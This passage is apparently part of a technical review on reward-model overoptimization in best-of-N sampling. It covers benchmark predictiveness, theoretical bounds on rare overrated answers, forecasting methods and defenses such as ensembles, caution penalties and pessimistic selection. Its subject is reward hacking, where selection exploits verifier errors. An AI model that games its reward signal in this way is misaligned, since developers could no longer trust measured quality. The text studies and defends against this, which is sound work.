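Kim and colleagues' γ has a related weakness, although it is measured by selecting from up to N = 1,024 samples. It is the total gap between the verifier's curve and the gold standard's, so a steady shortfall and a late collapse can give the same value. Suppose the gold standard's gain rises linearly with the square root of KL distance. One verifier achieves 40% of that gain at every N. Another does better at first, but peaks at N = 16 and has lost almost two-thirds of its peak gain by N = 1,024. The area between each verifier's curve and the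 gold standard's is the same, so both have the same γ, and a benchmark that predicts γ perfectly would rate them equally.

### What a correlation across reward models can show

The strongest evidence for benchmarks comes from Malik and colleagues. They had Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, write 16 answers to each prompt from seven evaluations covering mathematics, code, factual knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. For each of 113 reward models, they recorded the accuracy or quality of the answers it scored highest. A reward model's average result correlated with its RewardBench 2 score at 0.87.

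The correlation of 0.87 is good evidence that a reward model with a high score will usually select better answers at N = 16 than one with a low score. It can't show whether either model's results decline at larger N, because it compares reward models at a single N. If the results of all 113 reward models fell by 20 points between N = 16 and N = 1,000, the correlation at N = 1,000 would still be 0.87.

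The choice of generator also matters. Malik and colleagues tried stronger models, including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, but so many of their 16 answers were right that the choice of reward model made less difference. Results on the seven evaluations also stopped correlating with each other. The researchers therefore kept the weaker generator, which is a sensible way to make differences between reward models visible, but it means 0.87 describes a favourable case. A developer with a strong generator and hard prompts may see a weaker relationship.

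A correlation also depends on how widely the reward models differ in quality. Malik and colleagues list scores on several benchmarks for 17 reward models that they also used for training, including a few deliberately trained on reversed preferences. The table gives correlations, calculated from those scores, with best-of-16 results, first for all 17 models and then without the three that scored lowest on RewardBench 2.

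| Benchmark | All 17 reward models | Without the lowest 3 |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| RewardBench 2 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| RM-Bench | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| PPE, correctness | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| PPE, human preference | 0.99 | 0.88 |

All five benchmarks detect the broken reward models, which explains much of the correlation in the first column. The worst broken model reached only 20.8 in the best-of-16 test, while the 14 models in the second column scored between 48.0 and 56.4. The lower correlations in the second column are the ones that apply to a developer choosing among decent reward models. The order of the benchmarks in that column is not reliable, because it is based on 14 closely related models.

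Benchmark scores predicted the results of reinforcement learning less well than those of best-of-N sampling. Among reward models that matched the generator and its training prompts, scores from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2 all led to nearly the same quality after PPO. Three reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct scored higher, at about 70 to 73, and did best in the best-of-16 test, but training against them improved the starting model only slightly. Wen and colleagues also found a weaker rank correlation for PPO (0.61) than for best-of-N (0.75).

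### When rank accuracy predicted the failures

Gui and colleagues' data provide the best evidence against the argument, although their theory supports it. They split the prompts for each of the 65 PPE combinations in half. On one half, they measured tail excess (how much more accurate the top-ranked answers are than the average answer) and rank accuracy, and found the best N up to 32. On the other half, they checked whether stopping at that N clearly beat N = 32. Swapping the halves gave 130 tests. A smaller N was clearly better in nine, eight on the programming task MBPP+ and one on the science questions in GPQA.

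| Predictor | AUC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Low tail excess | 0.983 | 0.825 |
| Low rank accuracy | 0.972 | 0.747 |
| Spread of the top scores, without gold labels | 0.355 | 0.057 |

AUC is the same measure as AUROC, but here it measures how well the predictor separates the nine tests where a smaller N helped from the tests where it didn't. Average precision measures how well the predictor puts those nine tests at the top of its list, and a random predictor would score about 0.07.

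Tail excess was slightly ahead of rank accuracy on both measures, but the difference could be chance. Pairing each of the nine positive tests with each of the 121 others gives 1,089 pairs. Tail excess put about 19 of them in the wrong order, and rank accuracy about 30. The 95% interval for the difference in average precision runs from −0.015 to 0.215. With so few failures to predict, the data are consistent with both no advantage for tail excess and a substantial one.

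Rank accuracy did well because the six reward models with negative tail excess on MBPP+ were poor throughout the ranking, so simple pairwise comparisons would have identified them. At least up to N = 32, none of the 65 combinations behaved like the simulated verifier that had good rank accuracy but declined late.

This success was for rank accuracy measured on the same task and the same generators' answers, which differs from a general benchmark score. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B scored 73.1 on RewardBench 2, among the leading reward models that Malik and colleagues list. Yet it was one of the six that failed on MBPP+, where it ordered pairs little better than chance. RewardBench 2 has no separate section for code, so a developer could not have predicted this failure from the model's average score.

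The third predictor, the spread of the top scores, did worse than chance because it depends only on the verifier's scores and not on which answers are right. Both of the measures that worked on these data needed gold labels.

### Choosing between the two kinds of test

Benchmarks are a quick way to narrow down a long list of reward models. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 takes about eight minutes to run on an 8-billion-parameter reward model, whereas Kim and colleagues needed more than 500,000 scored answers per reward model to measure γ. A benchmark can reliably rule out reward models that are broken or much worse than the rest, and separate scores by subject can show where a reward model is weak.

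Benchmark prompts should match the subject of the intended use, because an overall average can hide a weakness that matters to a developer. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with best-of-N results on mathematics, compared with 0.29 for accuracy on easy chat prompts. For code, accuracy on code prompts was also the best predictor, at 0.72.

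For developers who build their own benchmark, Kim and colleagues recommend preferred and rejected answers that differ in correctness but as little as possible in length or style. They also recommend giving each prompt several rejected answers, drawn from many models. They warn against tuning a design until it predicts γ as closely as possible. One design with an r² near 0.9 for γ had an r² of 0.74 for results after PPO, while another design had an r² of more than 0.83 for those results.

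An intermediate option is to label a few random answers per prompt from the generator in use. This measures the verifier's rank accuracy on the right task and generator, and in Gui and colleagues' data it was enough to find nearly all the failures up to N = 32. Finding errors that occur only at the very top of the ranking still requires labelling the answers the verifier selects.

Evaluators can save the wrong answers a verifier selects in these tests and use them as rejected answers in later benchmarks. These items are much harder than random ones, but they put that verifier at a disadvantage because each one is a mistake it made. A new verifier may score higher on them and still make just as many errors elsewhere. To compare the two fairly, evaluators need to have both verifiers select answers from the same new pool and then label both sets.

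Only a test under selection can determine which N to use or how much accuracy falls beyond it. The result applies only to the task, generator and verifier tested, but a developer can use one stored pool of samples to compare every verifier of interest.

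## What a test up to one N says about a larger N

Suppose 1 candidate in 10,000 is a wrong answer that the verifier always ranks first. Only 1% of pools of 100 contain such a candidate, so these candidates lower accuracy at N = 100 by at most one percentage point, well within the margin of error for 500 prompts. At N = 10,000, 63% of pools contain one.

### How much damage a rare defect can do

Take two verifiers whose calibration curves Q(u), the expected accuracy at each quantile of the ranking, differ only in the top fraction δ. All N candidates fall below that fraction with probability (1 − δ)^N, and in that case the two verifiers are equally accurate on average. Their results can therefore differ only in the remaining cases, and by no more than the gap between the best and worst possible answers. This gives a bound that Gui and colleagues prove:

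difference at N ≤ (r_max − r_min) · (1 − (1 − δ)^N),

where r_max and r_min are the highest and lowest possible quality. For pass-or-fail labels the range is 1, and the table shows the largest possible loss of accuracy.

| N | δ = 1 in 1,000 | δ = 1 in 10,000 | δ = 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 points | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 63.2 | 9.5 | 1.0 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9 | 63.2 | 9.5 |

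The loss grows almost in proportion to N until N approaches 1/δ, then levels off. The bound is exact when the defect lowers accuracy by the full range throughout the top fraction.

The opening example assumes that the flaw is equally common on every prompt. If all the overrated answers were on 1% of the prompts, and made up 1 in 100 candidates there, the overall rate would still be 1 in 10,000. Average accuracy could then never fall by more than one percentage point, although the system would almost always fail on those prompts at N = 10,000. For a given overall rate, an even spread across prompts lowers average accuracy the most.

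### Why no tested range rules out a later fall

An accuracy curve measured up to a pool size K cannot rule out a decline at larger N, however good it looks. Gui and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any verifier, a second one whose accuracy stays as close to the first's as desired up to K, say within one percentage point, but returns to that of a random pick at much larger N.

One version of the proof runs both verifiers on the same candidates. The second verifier gives each candidate the same score as the first, except that with a small probability π it replaces the error in that score with a draw from a heavy-tailed distribution, which occasionally produces huge errors. With probability (1 − π)^N it replaces none of the N errors, and both verifiers select the same answer. Their accuracies therefore differ by at most Nπ. For K = 1,000 and a tolerance of one percentage point, π can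 be 1 in 100,000.

As N grows far beyond K, nearly all the highest scores come from the replaced errors. These errors are so large that the score is almost unrelated to the answer's quality, so picking the highest-scoring answer becomes no better than picking at random. If the first verifier's errors follow a bell curve, its accuracy approaches 100% instead, even though the two verifiers' accuracies stay within a percentage point of each other up to N = 1,000.

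Testing more prompts narrows the tolerance but doesn't remove the problem, because a small enough π still fits within it. Halving π doubles the range of N over which the two verifiers look alike.

The result shows only that a later fall is possible. The second verifier exists only in the proof, which gives no estimate of how many real verifiers have such a defect. Gui and colleagues found few clear declines among real reward models, although their pools held at most 256 answers per prompt. Testing up to the N that a system will use is still useful, because a system that never draws more than K candidates loses very little to a defect that is invisible up to K.

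Accuracy measured at one N also sets a minimum for accuracy at a larger N. A pool of 10,000 candidates can be split into ten groups of 1,000. The candidate the verifier scores highest overall also scores highest in its own group, so if it is wrong, at least one of the ten group winners is wrong. The error rate at N = 10,000 is therefore at most ten times the error rate at N = 1,000. A verifier that is right 99% of the time at N = 1,000 must be right at least 90% of the time at N = 10,000. If it is right only 60% of the time at N = 1,000, the same argument guarantees at least 20% accuracy at N = 2,000 but gives no guarantee at N = 3,000.

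### How the distribution of errors decides the outcome

Predicting accuracy far beyond K requires an assumption about the verifier's errors. In the simplest model, the score is the true quality plus an error that doesn't depend on quality, and quality is bounded. A very high score can then come from a good answer with a large error or a bad answer with an even larger one. Accuracy at large N depends on how much rarer the larger error is.

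Let correct answers have quality 1 and wrong answers quality 0. An answer with score s has an error of s − 1 if it is correct and s if it is wrong. The score therefore multiplies the odds that the answer is correct by p(s − 1)/p(s), where p is the density of the errors. The table compares three error distributions when half of the generator's answers are correct. Laplace errors become rarer by the same factor with each extra unit of size. Student-t errors resemble a bell curve near the centre but have heavy tails, which get heavier as the degrees-of-freedom parameter decreases.

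| Errors, all with scale 1 | Correct at score 3 | At score 5 | At score 10 | At score 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian (bell curve) | 92% | 99% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| Laplace | 73% | 73% | 73% | 73% |
| Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom | 75% | 68% | 60% | 51% |

Larger N brings higher winning scores, so each row shows how accuracy will change as N grows. Gui and colleagues prove the general result. With Gaussian errors, accuracy keeps improving towards the best possible, although the remaining error rate shrinks more slowly than any power of N. With Laplace errors of scale b, selection multiplies the odds of a correct answer by at most e^(1/b), and accuracy quickly levels off at that limit. With heavy-tailed errors, accuracy eventually returns to the generator's average, so if any N beats a random pick, some finite N is best.

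Gui and colleagues calculated the best N for Student-t errors of scale 1 and scale 3, with a base accuracy of 50%. It is 5 with one degree of freedom, 11 with three, and between 22 and 24 with five. The larger scale mainly lowered the peak and hardly changed the N at which it occurred.

Another simulation used pools of up to 512 candidates, with quality spread evenly over a fixed range. It covered six correlations between score and quality, from 0.5 to 0.95, for each type of error. As the pool grew, the selected candidate's quality never fell with Gaussian errors and showed no clear decline with Laplace errors. With Student-t errors with 2.5, 3, 4 or 6 degrees of freedom, it clearly declined at all six correlations.

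With ν = 30 degrees of freedom, quality was still rising at N = 512 in every simulation, even though in theory it must eventually return to the average. The advantage over a random pick shrinks roughly as N^(−1/ν). At N = 512, this factor is 0.08 for ν = 2.5 but 0.81 for ν = 30. Anyone who saw only the simulated curve for ν = 30 would have concluded that the errors were Gaussian.

A higher correlation between score and quality delayed the decline and made it smaller. With 2.5 degrees of freedom, raising the correlation from 0.5 to 0.95 moved the peak in quality from N = 12 to N = 32, and the drop between the peak and N = 512 shrank from 0.50 to 0.30 standard deviations. With 6 degrees of freedom and a correlation of 0.95, quality peaked at N = 128 and then fell by only 0.02 standard deviations. A better verifier can therefore pass a test that goes up to a few hundred samples even if it makes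 the same kind of errors that cause a worse one to fail.

### When worse answers get noisier scores

Gaussian errors guarantee steady improvement as N grows only if they are equally large for good and bad answers. If the errors are widest at one level of quality, selection at very large N returns answers of that level, even if their average score is low. Yano and colleagues' result for wrong answers with more widely spread scores is the special case where answers are either right or wrong.

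In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this pattern, where worse answers get noisier scores, quality fell by as much as 1.94 standard deviations. That drop took it below the quality of a random pick, because even the best possible answer was only 1.73 standard deviations above average. When better answers got the noisier scores instead, quality was highest at N = 512 for all six correlations. In another test, the errors were equally wide for the best and worst answers and narrower in between. Quality didn't decline there when the answers' quality was spread evenly over its range. Uneven noise therefore hurts only when bad answers produce most of the extreme scores.

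### Forecasting beyond the tested range

The simplest way to forecast results at a larger N is to fit a formula to the measured curve and extend it. Gao and colleagues' law extended well to N = 60,000, but a formula can't predict a change that it has no term for. Power laws, which researchers often fit to coverage, tend to predict continued growth even where the verifier's false positives impose a ceiling.

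Another approach is to estimate the tail of the errors from the scores of wrong answers. Gui and colleagues recommend plotting the log of the share of wrong answers that score above each threshold. If the line gets steadily steeper, the errors resemble a bell curve. A straight line suggests a Laplace-like plateau, and a flattening line suggests heavy tails.

This method assumes that score equals quality plus independent error. Cubing every score would make the tail look heavier without changing which answers the verifier selects. A plot of 10,000 wrong answers also contains almost no information about errors rarer than 1 in 10,000. Gui and colleagues didn't try the plot on their public data, which had only 32 answers per prompt. They advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

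A third method is SPLIT, which Iyengar developed for dividing a computing budget among generators, samples and verification. It uses a labelled pilot, typically 8 to 64 samples per task, to estimate how task difficulty and the verifier's error rates vary, then forecasts the success rate at larger N with a formula. Iyengar compared these forecasts with power laws fitted to the same pilots. The table gives the average size of the error, in percentage points, over all N beyond the pilot.

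| Forecast | Largest N | SPLIT | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated accept-or-reject verifier, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 1.9 | 7.6 |
| Public tests on CodeContests | 8,192 | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Original tests on HumanEval | about 128 | 1.7 | 2.1 |
| Language-model verifier with a threshold, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Highest verifier score, SWE-bench Verified | 16 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
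| Coverage, MATH and CodeContests | 8,192 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

SPLIT did better with verifiers that accept or reject, but worse at predicting coverage and ordinary best-of-N, which picks the sample with the highest score. A likely reason is that every sample in the pilot helps estimate an accept-or-reject verifier's average error rates, while best-of-N depends on the highest scores, and a pilot contains few of those. Iyengar found the best-of-N forecast very sensitive to those scores. Replacing the observed upper tail with a bell curve turned an overestimate of 5 points into an underestimate of 7, even though the forecast only went up to N = 16.

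The pilot also has to match the system in use. In a test of coverage with 175 software agents, Iyengar built a pilot from the oldest agents. When that pilot was small, every forecasting method badly underestimated the newer agents' results. SPLIT's formula treats samples for the same task as independent, so a generator that often repeats itself could bias the forecast at large N.

An inaccurate forecast can still help a developer choose between options, because errors that affect all the options equally don't change their order. With a simulated verifier on MATH, the largest forecast error among the options averaged 11.1 points, yet the option SPLIT chose was on average only 0.54 points below the best. But a developer who wants to claim that a verifier is robust at a particular N needs an accurate forecast.

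### Why even an exact curve may not be enough

Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) proved in *ROC-n-reroll* that forecasts can fail even without measurement error. The clearest case is rejection sampling, which draws candidates until one scores above a threshold. If the threshold admits the top-scoring tenth of the generator's answers, the system draws ten candidates on average. Tests with budgets of up to ten therefore show what share of that tenth is correct, but not where the correct answers rank within it.

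For example, 60% of the answers in the highest-scoring tenth might be correct. As the threshold rises, accuracy approaches 100% if the correct answers have the highest scores within that tenth, and 0% if the wrong ones do. Both outcomes are consistent with the same results at smaller budgets.

If precision never falls as the score rises, accuracy can't decline as N grows, but it could still settle anywhere in a wide range. Suppose 60% of the answers in the top tenth by score are correct, and 50% of the answers just below it. If precision is 60% throughout the top tenth, a larger N adds nothing. But if the top 2% of all answers are entirely correct and the next 8% are half correct, accuracy eventually reaches 100%.

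Dorner and colleagues make the argument with the ROC curve, which plots the share of correct answers the verifier accepts against the share of wrong answers it accepts, as the threshold changes. Small budgets correspond to lenient thresholds at the upper right of the curve, and large budgets to strict thresholds at the lower left. The curve's shape at one end puts few limits on its shape at the other. They report a similar result for best-of-N, which approaches the same accuracy as rejection sampling as compute grows without limit. In one example, several verifiers judged answers by Qwen3-1.7B to a single GSM8K question. Their accuracy was similar at small budgets but diverged at larger ones.

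Iyengar's more successful forecasts are consistent with this. The proof covers every verifier that fits the measured results, including very unusual ones, while SPLIT assumes that patterns in the pilot continue. That assumption may usually hold, but the measured curve cannot confirm it.

### How to word a robustness claim

A defensible claim includes the largest N tested, the prompts, the generator with its sampling settings, and the smallest defect that the test would have detected. The bound on rare defects gives the last of these. Suppose a verifier's accuracy is 80% and the test would reliably detect a drop of 4 points. If a fraction δ of candidates are wrong answers that the verifier always selects when they appear, they lower accuracy by 80 · (1 − (1 − δ)^N) points. At N = 1,000, the drop reaches 4 points when δ is about 1 in 19,500.

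A defect of that size would lower accuracy by 32 points at N = 10,000. The calculation also assumes that accuracy would otherwise have stayed flat. If selection was improving for other reasons, the improvement could hide a somewhat more common defect.

Evaluators can detect much rarer defects if they look for a specific failure, such as code that deletes a user's files. If they find none among 500 winners at N = 1,000, each from a different prompt, the failure rate at that N is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. The rate at N = 10,000 is then below about 6%, by the argument about splitting a pool into groups. Few other claims about a larger N hold without an assumption about the verifier's errors, and this one requires only that candidates are independent and the verifier scores each one consistently.

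For the verifier with 80% accuracy, a careful claim might read:

Accuracy was 80% at N = 1,000 on 500 held-out programming problems, with answers sampled from generator G at temperature 0.8. There was no detectable decline from any smaller N tested. If accuracy would otherwise have been flat, the test would have detected wrong answers that the verifier always picks when they appear, as long as they made up at least 1 in 19,500 candidates on every problem. This result does not establish accuracy at larger N.

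The claim no longer applies if the developer changes the generator, its sampling settings or the kind of prompts, since any of these changes can make a rare wrong answer common.

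## Judging whether a defense works

A defense changes the verifier or the selection rule to avoid selecting bad candidates at large N. Developers can combine several reward models, penalize unusual answers, rely less strictly on the score when choosing, or draw fewer candidates. The usual evidence is a curve that falls as N grows without the defense and stays level when the defense is used. But a level curve can also come from a defense that only delays the fall to a larger N, or from one that makes selection worse at every N.

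### The claim to test

A defense works if it limits how far true accuracy falls as N grows to a stated maximum, without lowering accuracy too much at small N. Evaluators need to set these limits before they see the results. For example, accuracy may fall no more than 2 points from its peak as N grows to 1,000, and at N = 4 it may be at most 3 points below the accuracy of the undefended verifier.

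Failing to detect a fall doesn't show that the drop is within the 2-point limit. If the measured drop is 1 point, with an interval from −1 to 3, the true drop could be zero or more than 2 points. Showing that the drop is within the limit requires the whole interval to lie below 2 points, which usually takes more prompts than detecting a large fall.

### Four ways to get a curve that doesn't fall

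The invented verifier that overrates 1 candidate in 1,000 shows the possibilities. Without a defense, its accuracy peaks at N = 24. The table shows four defenses:

- The first removes the fall. It ranks all the overrated answers last, but also a tenth of the correct ones.
- The second delays the fall. It corrects nine in ten of the overrated answers and leaves 1 candidate in 10,000 overrated.
- The third lowers the whole curve. It returns a random candidate from the top half of the ranking.
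- The fourth stops the search early. It ignores every candidate after the 24th.

| N | No defense | Fall removed | Fall delayed | Curve lowered | Search stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 4 | 58.8% | 54.8% | 59.0% | 38.5% | 58.8% |
| 24 | 97.2% | 99.1% | 99.3% | 40.0% | 97.2% |
| 100 | 90.5% | over 99.9% | 99.0% | 40.0% | 97.2% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | over 99.9% | 90.5% | 40.0% | 97.2% |
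| 10,000 | under 0.1% | over 99.9% | 36.8% | 40.0% | 97.2% |

The third defense beats the undefended verifier by 3 points at N = 1,000 but is 57 points behind it at N = 24. The defense's curve also never falls, so its shape doesn't reveal this loss. Measuring both curves at small N does.

The first two defenses are within about a point of each other at N = 24 and N = 100, so a test that stops at N = 100 cannot distinguish them. The position of the accuracy peak is also a poor guide to how well a defense works. The second defense moves the peak only from N = 24 to about 35, even though each later loss of accuracy takes ten times as many candidates as it did without the defense.

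Stopping early is a good defense if the developer can find the right N. It also takes the least compute, so a more elaborate defense has to beat it. In this example, that means exceeding 97.2% at some N the developer has enough compute to run.

### The comparison, step by step

1. Measure the undefended curve well past its peak, for instance up to ten times the peak N. If the curve doesn't fall, the experiment cannot show that a defense prevents a fall. Nearly all the maths curves that Gui and colleagues measured would have been useless for this purpose.

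2. Split the prompts into a tuning set and a test set. Use the tuning set to choose the defense's settings and also the undefended verifier's best N. If evaluators try six penalty strengths on the test prompts and report the best, they give the defense six chances to benefit from noise.

3. Generate one fixed pool of candidates for each test prompt and let both verifiers choose from it. At each N, subtract one verifier's result from the other's prompt by prompt, then average. With 500 prompts and accuracies near 50%, two separate experiments would give this difference a standard error of about 3.2 points. If the two verifiers choose from the same candidates, and only one of them is right on 10% of the prompts, the standard error is at most 1.4 points.

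4. Collect gold labels for both verifiers' winners, since the two select different answers.

5. Compare the systems at equal total compute. If a candidate costs g to generate and v to score, and the defense raises the scoring cost to w, then N undefended candidates cost as much as N(g + v)/(g + w) defended ones. Past the peak, though, a larger budget only makes the undefended system worse, so it must be free to leave part of the budget unspent and use the N that did best on the tuning set.

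6. Draw fresh candidates for new prompts if the developer trained the defense on earlier failures. The new training may have made the verifier overrate other answers, and those appear only among its own winners.

7. Repeat the comparison with several generators. A defense can look unnecessary with one generator and essential with another, as the Eurus reward model's very different drops on MBPP+ suggest.

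The exact estimator for a fixed pool and the simultaneous intervals described earlier apply to both curves. Defenses that draw a random answer or a second batch of candidates need a separate calculation, because the rank formula assumes that the top-scoring candidate is selected.

### Defenses that change the scores

An ensemble scores every candidate with several reward models. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean. Taking the lowest score protects against a bad answer if at least one of the five models rates it correctly. Taking the mean protects less, since one very high score can still make a bad answer rank first.

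They followed the design of Gao and colleagues' 2022 experiments, using open models. The generator had 1.4 billion parameters, each reward model in the main test had 44 million, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters supplied the gold scores. N went up to 12,500. In one version, they flipped a quarter of the training labels to imitate disagreement between human raters.

Gold scores never declined with the lowest score or the variance penalty, but they declined with the mean when the labels were noisy. At the largest N, the ensembles' gold scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. A single reward model may be well past its peak at that N, so these percentages don't show how much of the gain a developer could get by using a smaller N.

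The extra compute for scoring matters little in the main test. If compute is proportional to the number of parameters, five small reward models add about 12% to the compute for each candidate, so 12,500 undefended candidates take as much compute as 11,100 defended ones. With five reward models of 1.3 billion parameters, a size that Coste and colleagues also tried, the same compute covers only about 4,300 defended candidates.

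The results could mean that the defense removed the fall or that it delayed the fall for a long time. All five reward models started from the same pretrained model and learned from the same data, so they probably share some errors. When all five overrate an answer, its lowest score is also high. Suppose each model overrates 1 candidate in 1,000, and all five overrate the same tenth of those. Taking the lowest score then gives exactly the delayed curve in the table. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) reached a more cautious conclusion. According to *From Curiosity to Caution*, it showed that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it. Coste and colleagues did not test a second generator or use gold labels from people or answer checks.

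*From Curiosity to Caution* (April 2026) proposes a penalty that needs only one reward model. The researchers train a second network to predict the reward model's internal state on ordinary answers from the generator. The prediction error is usually larger for unusual answers, where the reward model's score is less trustworthy. The selection rule subtracts a multiple of this error, the caution penalty, from the score.

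They trained the second network on answers to GSM8K training problems. Then they tested the method with one generator, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, for N from 1 to 512. The tests covered GSM8K, the harder MATH-500, and BigBench-Hard, a set of reasoning tasks mostly outside mathematics. The gold label was whether the final answer was correct.

| | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, peak | 79.3% | 11.5% | 17.3% |
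| Reward model, N = 512 | 71.5% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
| Reward model with caution, peak | 82.6% | 12.3% | 18.5% |
| Reward model with caution, N = 512 | 81.1% | 10.1% | 11.0% |
| Caution alone, peak | 81.3% | 13.6% | 22.9% |
| Caution alone, N = 512 | 80.3% | 11.9% | 22.1% |

The paper describes the defended GSM8K curve as rising at every N tested, but in its table accuracy drops 1.5 points from the peak to N = 512. The paper also reports a 15.5% improvement over the reward model's final accuracy. That figure matches a comparison of the defended peak with the undefended result at N = 512. With both at N = 512, the improvement is 13.4%, or 9.6 points.

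On GSM8K, the defense nearly removed the drop up to N = 512, shrinking it from 7.7 points to 1.5 while also raising the peak. The drop on MATH-500 hardly changed, from 3.0 points to 2.3. On BigBench-Hard, it roughly halved, from 15.6 points to 7.5, a large improvement that still leaves a clear drop. Using caution alone worked better than combining it with the reward model on both MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, so the reward model's scores made selection worse there.

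The choice of penalty strength could exaggerate the benefit. The paper's table of settings lists it as 0.8, but the accompanying text gives 0.2. Only 0.8 fits the results, and that value also had the highest accuracy in a trial on GSM8K itself. Choosing the penalty strength on separate prompts would rule out a lucky setting.

The other feature is the gold label. The researchers note that on easier problems, most responses contain the correct answer but some don't present it in the required format. Caution favours familiar-looking answers, which usually follow the format, so part of its gain may come from selecting correctly formatted answers rather than better mathematics. A label that accepts correct answers in any format would separate these effects. The method also needs to be tested with a second generator.

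### Defenses that soften the choice

Another approach is to choose at random among the candidates, with higher scores more likely to win. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, developed a version called inference-time pessimism. It gives an answer with score r the weight

max(0, (r − t)/β),

where the developer sets β and the program chooses the threshold t so that the average weight is 1. An answer with a weight of 3 becomes three times as likely as it is under the generator. With ordinary best-of-N, the top answer can become almost N times as likely. Here the factor can't exceed (r_max − t)/β, where r_max is the highest possible score, so an overrated answer that is rare enough stays rare however large N becomes.

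The method draws N candidates to estimate t. It then draws a second batch of up to N, accepts each candidate with a probability proportional to its weight, and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns one more sample without checking it.

Suppose the invented verifier scores the answers it overrates at 1.0, correct answers at 0.9 and all others at 0.5. As N grows, the shares of each kind among the returned answers approach the values below.

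| β | Correct | Overrated | Other wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 41.3% | 0.2% | 58.5% |
| 0.1 | 83.9% | 0.5% | 15.6% |
| 0.05 | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 89.6% | 10.4% | 0% |
| 0.0001 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

With β = 0.05, the method exceeds the undefended peak accuracy of 97.2% and stays at that higher level for any larger N. With β = 0.3, it only lowers the accuracy curve, and with β = 0.0001, accuracy falls as much as it does without the defense. The results therefore depend heavily on how well the developer chooses β.

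Let ε be the typical size of the reward model's error on ordinary samples. Huang and colleagues bound how far best-of-N falls short of a good comparison system. One term in the bound shrinks like 1/N and another grows like ε√N. Even at the best N, the shortfall can be of order ε^(2/3). They prove that pessimistic selection with the right β reduces this to order ε. For ε = 0.01, the shortfalls are 0.046 for best-of-N and 0.01 for pessimistic selection, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both are worst-case values, and the right β depends on quantities that the developer may not know.

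For a fixed β, the paper's theorem sets a floor that performance cannot drop below once N is large enough. This is weaker than the paper's description of performance as not degrading with N, because accuracy can still decline if it starts above the floor, as a footnote acknowledges. In the main example, on GSM8K with several generators and answer checking, the best-of-N curves rose and then fell, while the pessimistic curves did not.

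*From Curiosity to Caution*, which shares an author with this work, calls the method overly conservative at moderate N and says it struggles to beat ordinary best-of-N with a well-chosen N for most generators and reward models. In other words, the criticism is that the method partly lowers the curve. The GSM8K results do support the claim that the method prevents a fall over the tested range, but a developer also needs to know whether stopping at a smaller N without the defense would have done as well. That comparison requires choosing both the undefended N and β on the tuning set. Because the method draws two batches, evaluators should compare its result at N with undefended systems that use up to 2N candidates.

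Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, also found that pessimistic selection stops improving early. To fix this, they set the strictness separately for each prompt, using the pattern of the highest scores. They scale the scores to run from 0 to 1 and take the top K candidates, where K is about √N. They then compute the ratio between each candidate's distance from 1 and that of the candidate ranked just below the top K. The average logarithm of these ratios is κ.

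For example, with 16 candidates the top four scores might be 0.98, 0.97, 0.95 and 0.94, followed by 0.90. The distance from 0.90 to 1 is 0.10, which is 5 times the distance for 0.98 and 1.7 times the distance for 0.94. For these scores κ is about 1.0, but if the top four instead lie between 0.905 and 0.92, it is about 0.14. A high κ moves the rule towards cautious weights that rise linearly with the score, and a low κ towards weights that rise exponentially.

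Hsu and colleagues tested N from 1 to 1,024 on pools of 4,096 answers per prompt. They combined three generators with four reward models on GSM8K, MATH and multiple-choice science and maths questions, and checked the answers with a program. Another test, on general instructions, used a separate reward model as the gold standard. As N grew, best-of-N's performance typically rose and then fell, while pessimistic selection levelled off early. Best-of-Tails peaked higher than pessimistic selection and avoided the later fall.

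These results suggest that the method prevents a fall up to N = 1,024 while lowering the curve less, and they cover more generators than the ensemble or caution experiments. However, κ depends only on the scores, so the rule treats two verifiers with identical scores the same way, even if one puts correct answers at the top and the other puts wrong ones there. Hsu and colleagues also warn that κ is noisy below about 50 candidates and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters. A comparison by other researchers on a shared pool is still missing. Gui and colleagues wanted to include both Best-of-Tails and pessimistic selection in their comparison, but the public data lacked the score limits and generator probabilities that the methods need.

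### A cap on N

Gui and colleagues tested the simplest defense, drawing fewer candidates. They reused the split-half design from their comparison of tail excess with rank accuracy on the 65 public combinations. If the tail excess of the top four answers was negative in one half of the prompts, they capped N at whichever of eight values between 1 and 32 worked best on that half. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They then measured the gain on the other half.

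For comparison, they tested a softened rule on the same pools. It samples from all 32 candidates with weights e^(λu), where u is a candidate's position in the ranking, from 0 at the bottom to 1 at the top. At λ = 0 every candidate is equally likely, and a large λ favours the top of the ranking. They chose λ on half of the prompts and tested it on the other half, as they did for the cap.

| Gain over best-of-32, in percentage points | Cap on N | Softened rule |
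|---|---|---|
| All 65 combinations (95% interval) | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) |
| The six with negative tail excess (95% interval) | 9.24 (5.19 to 13.83) | 9.16 (5.11 to 13.39) |

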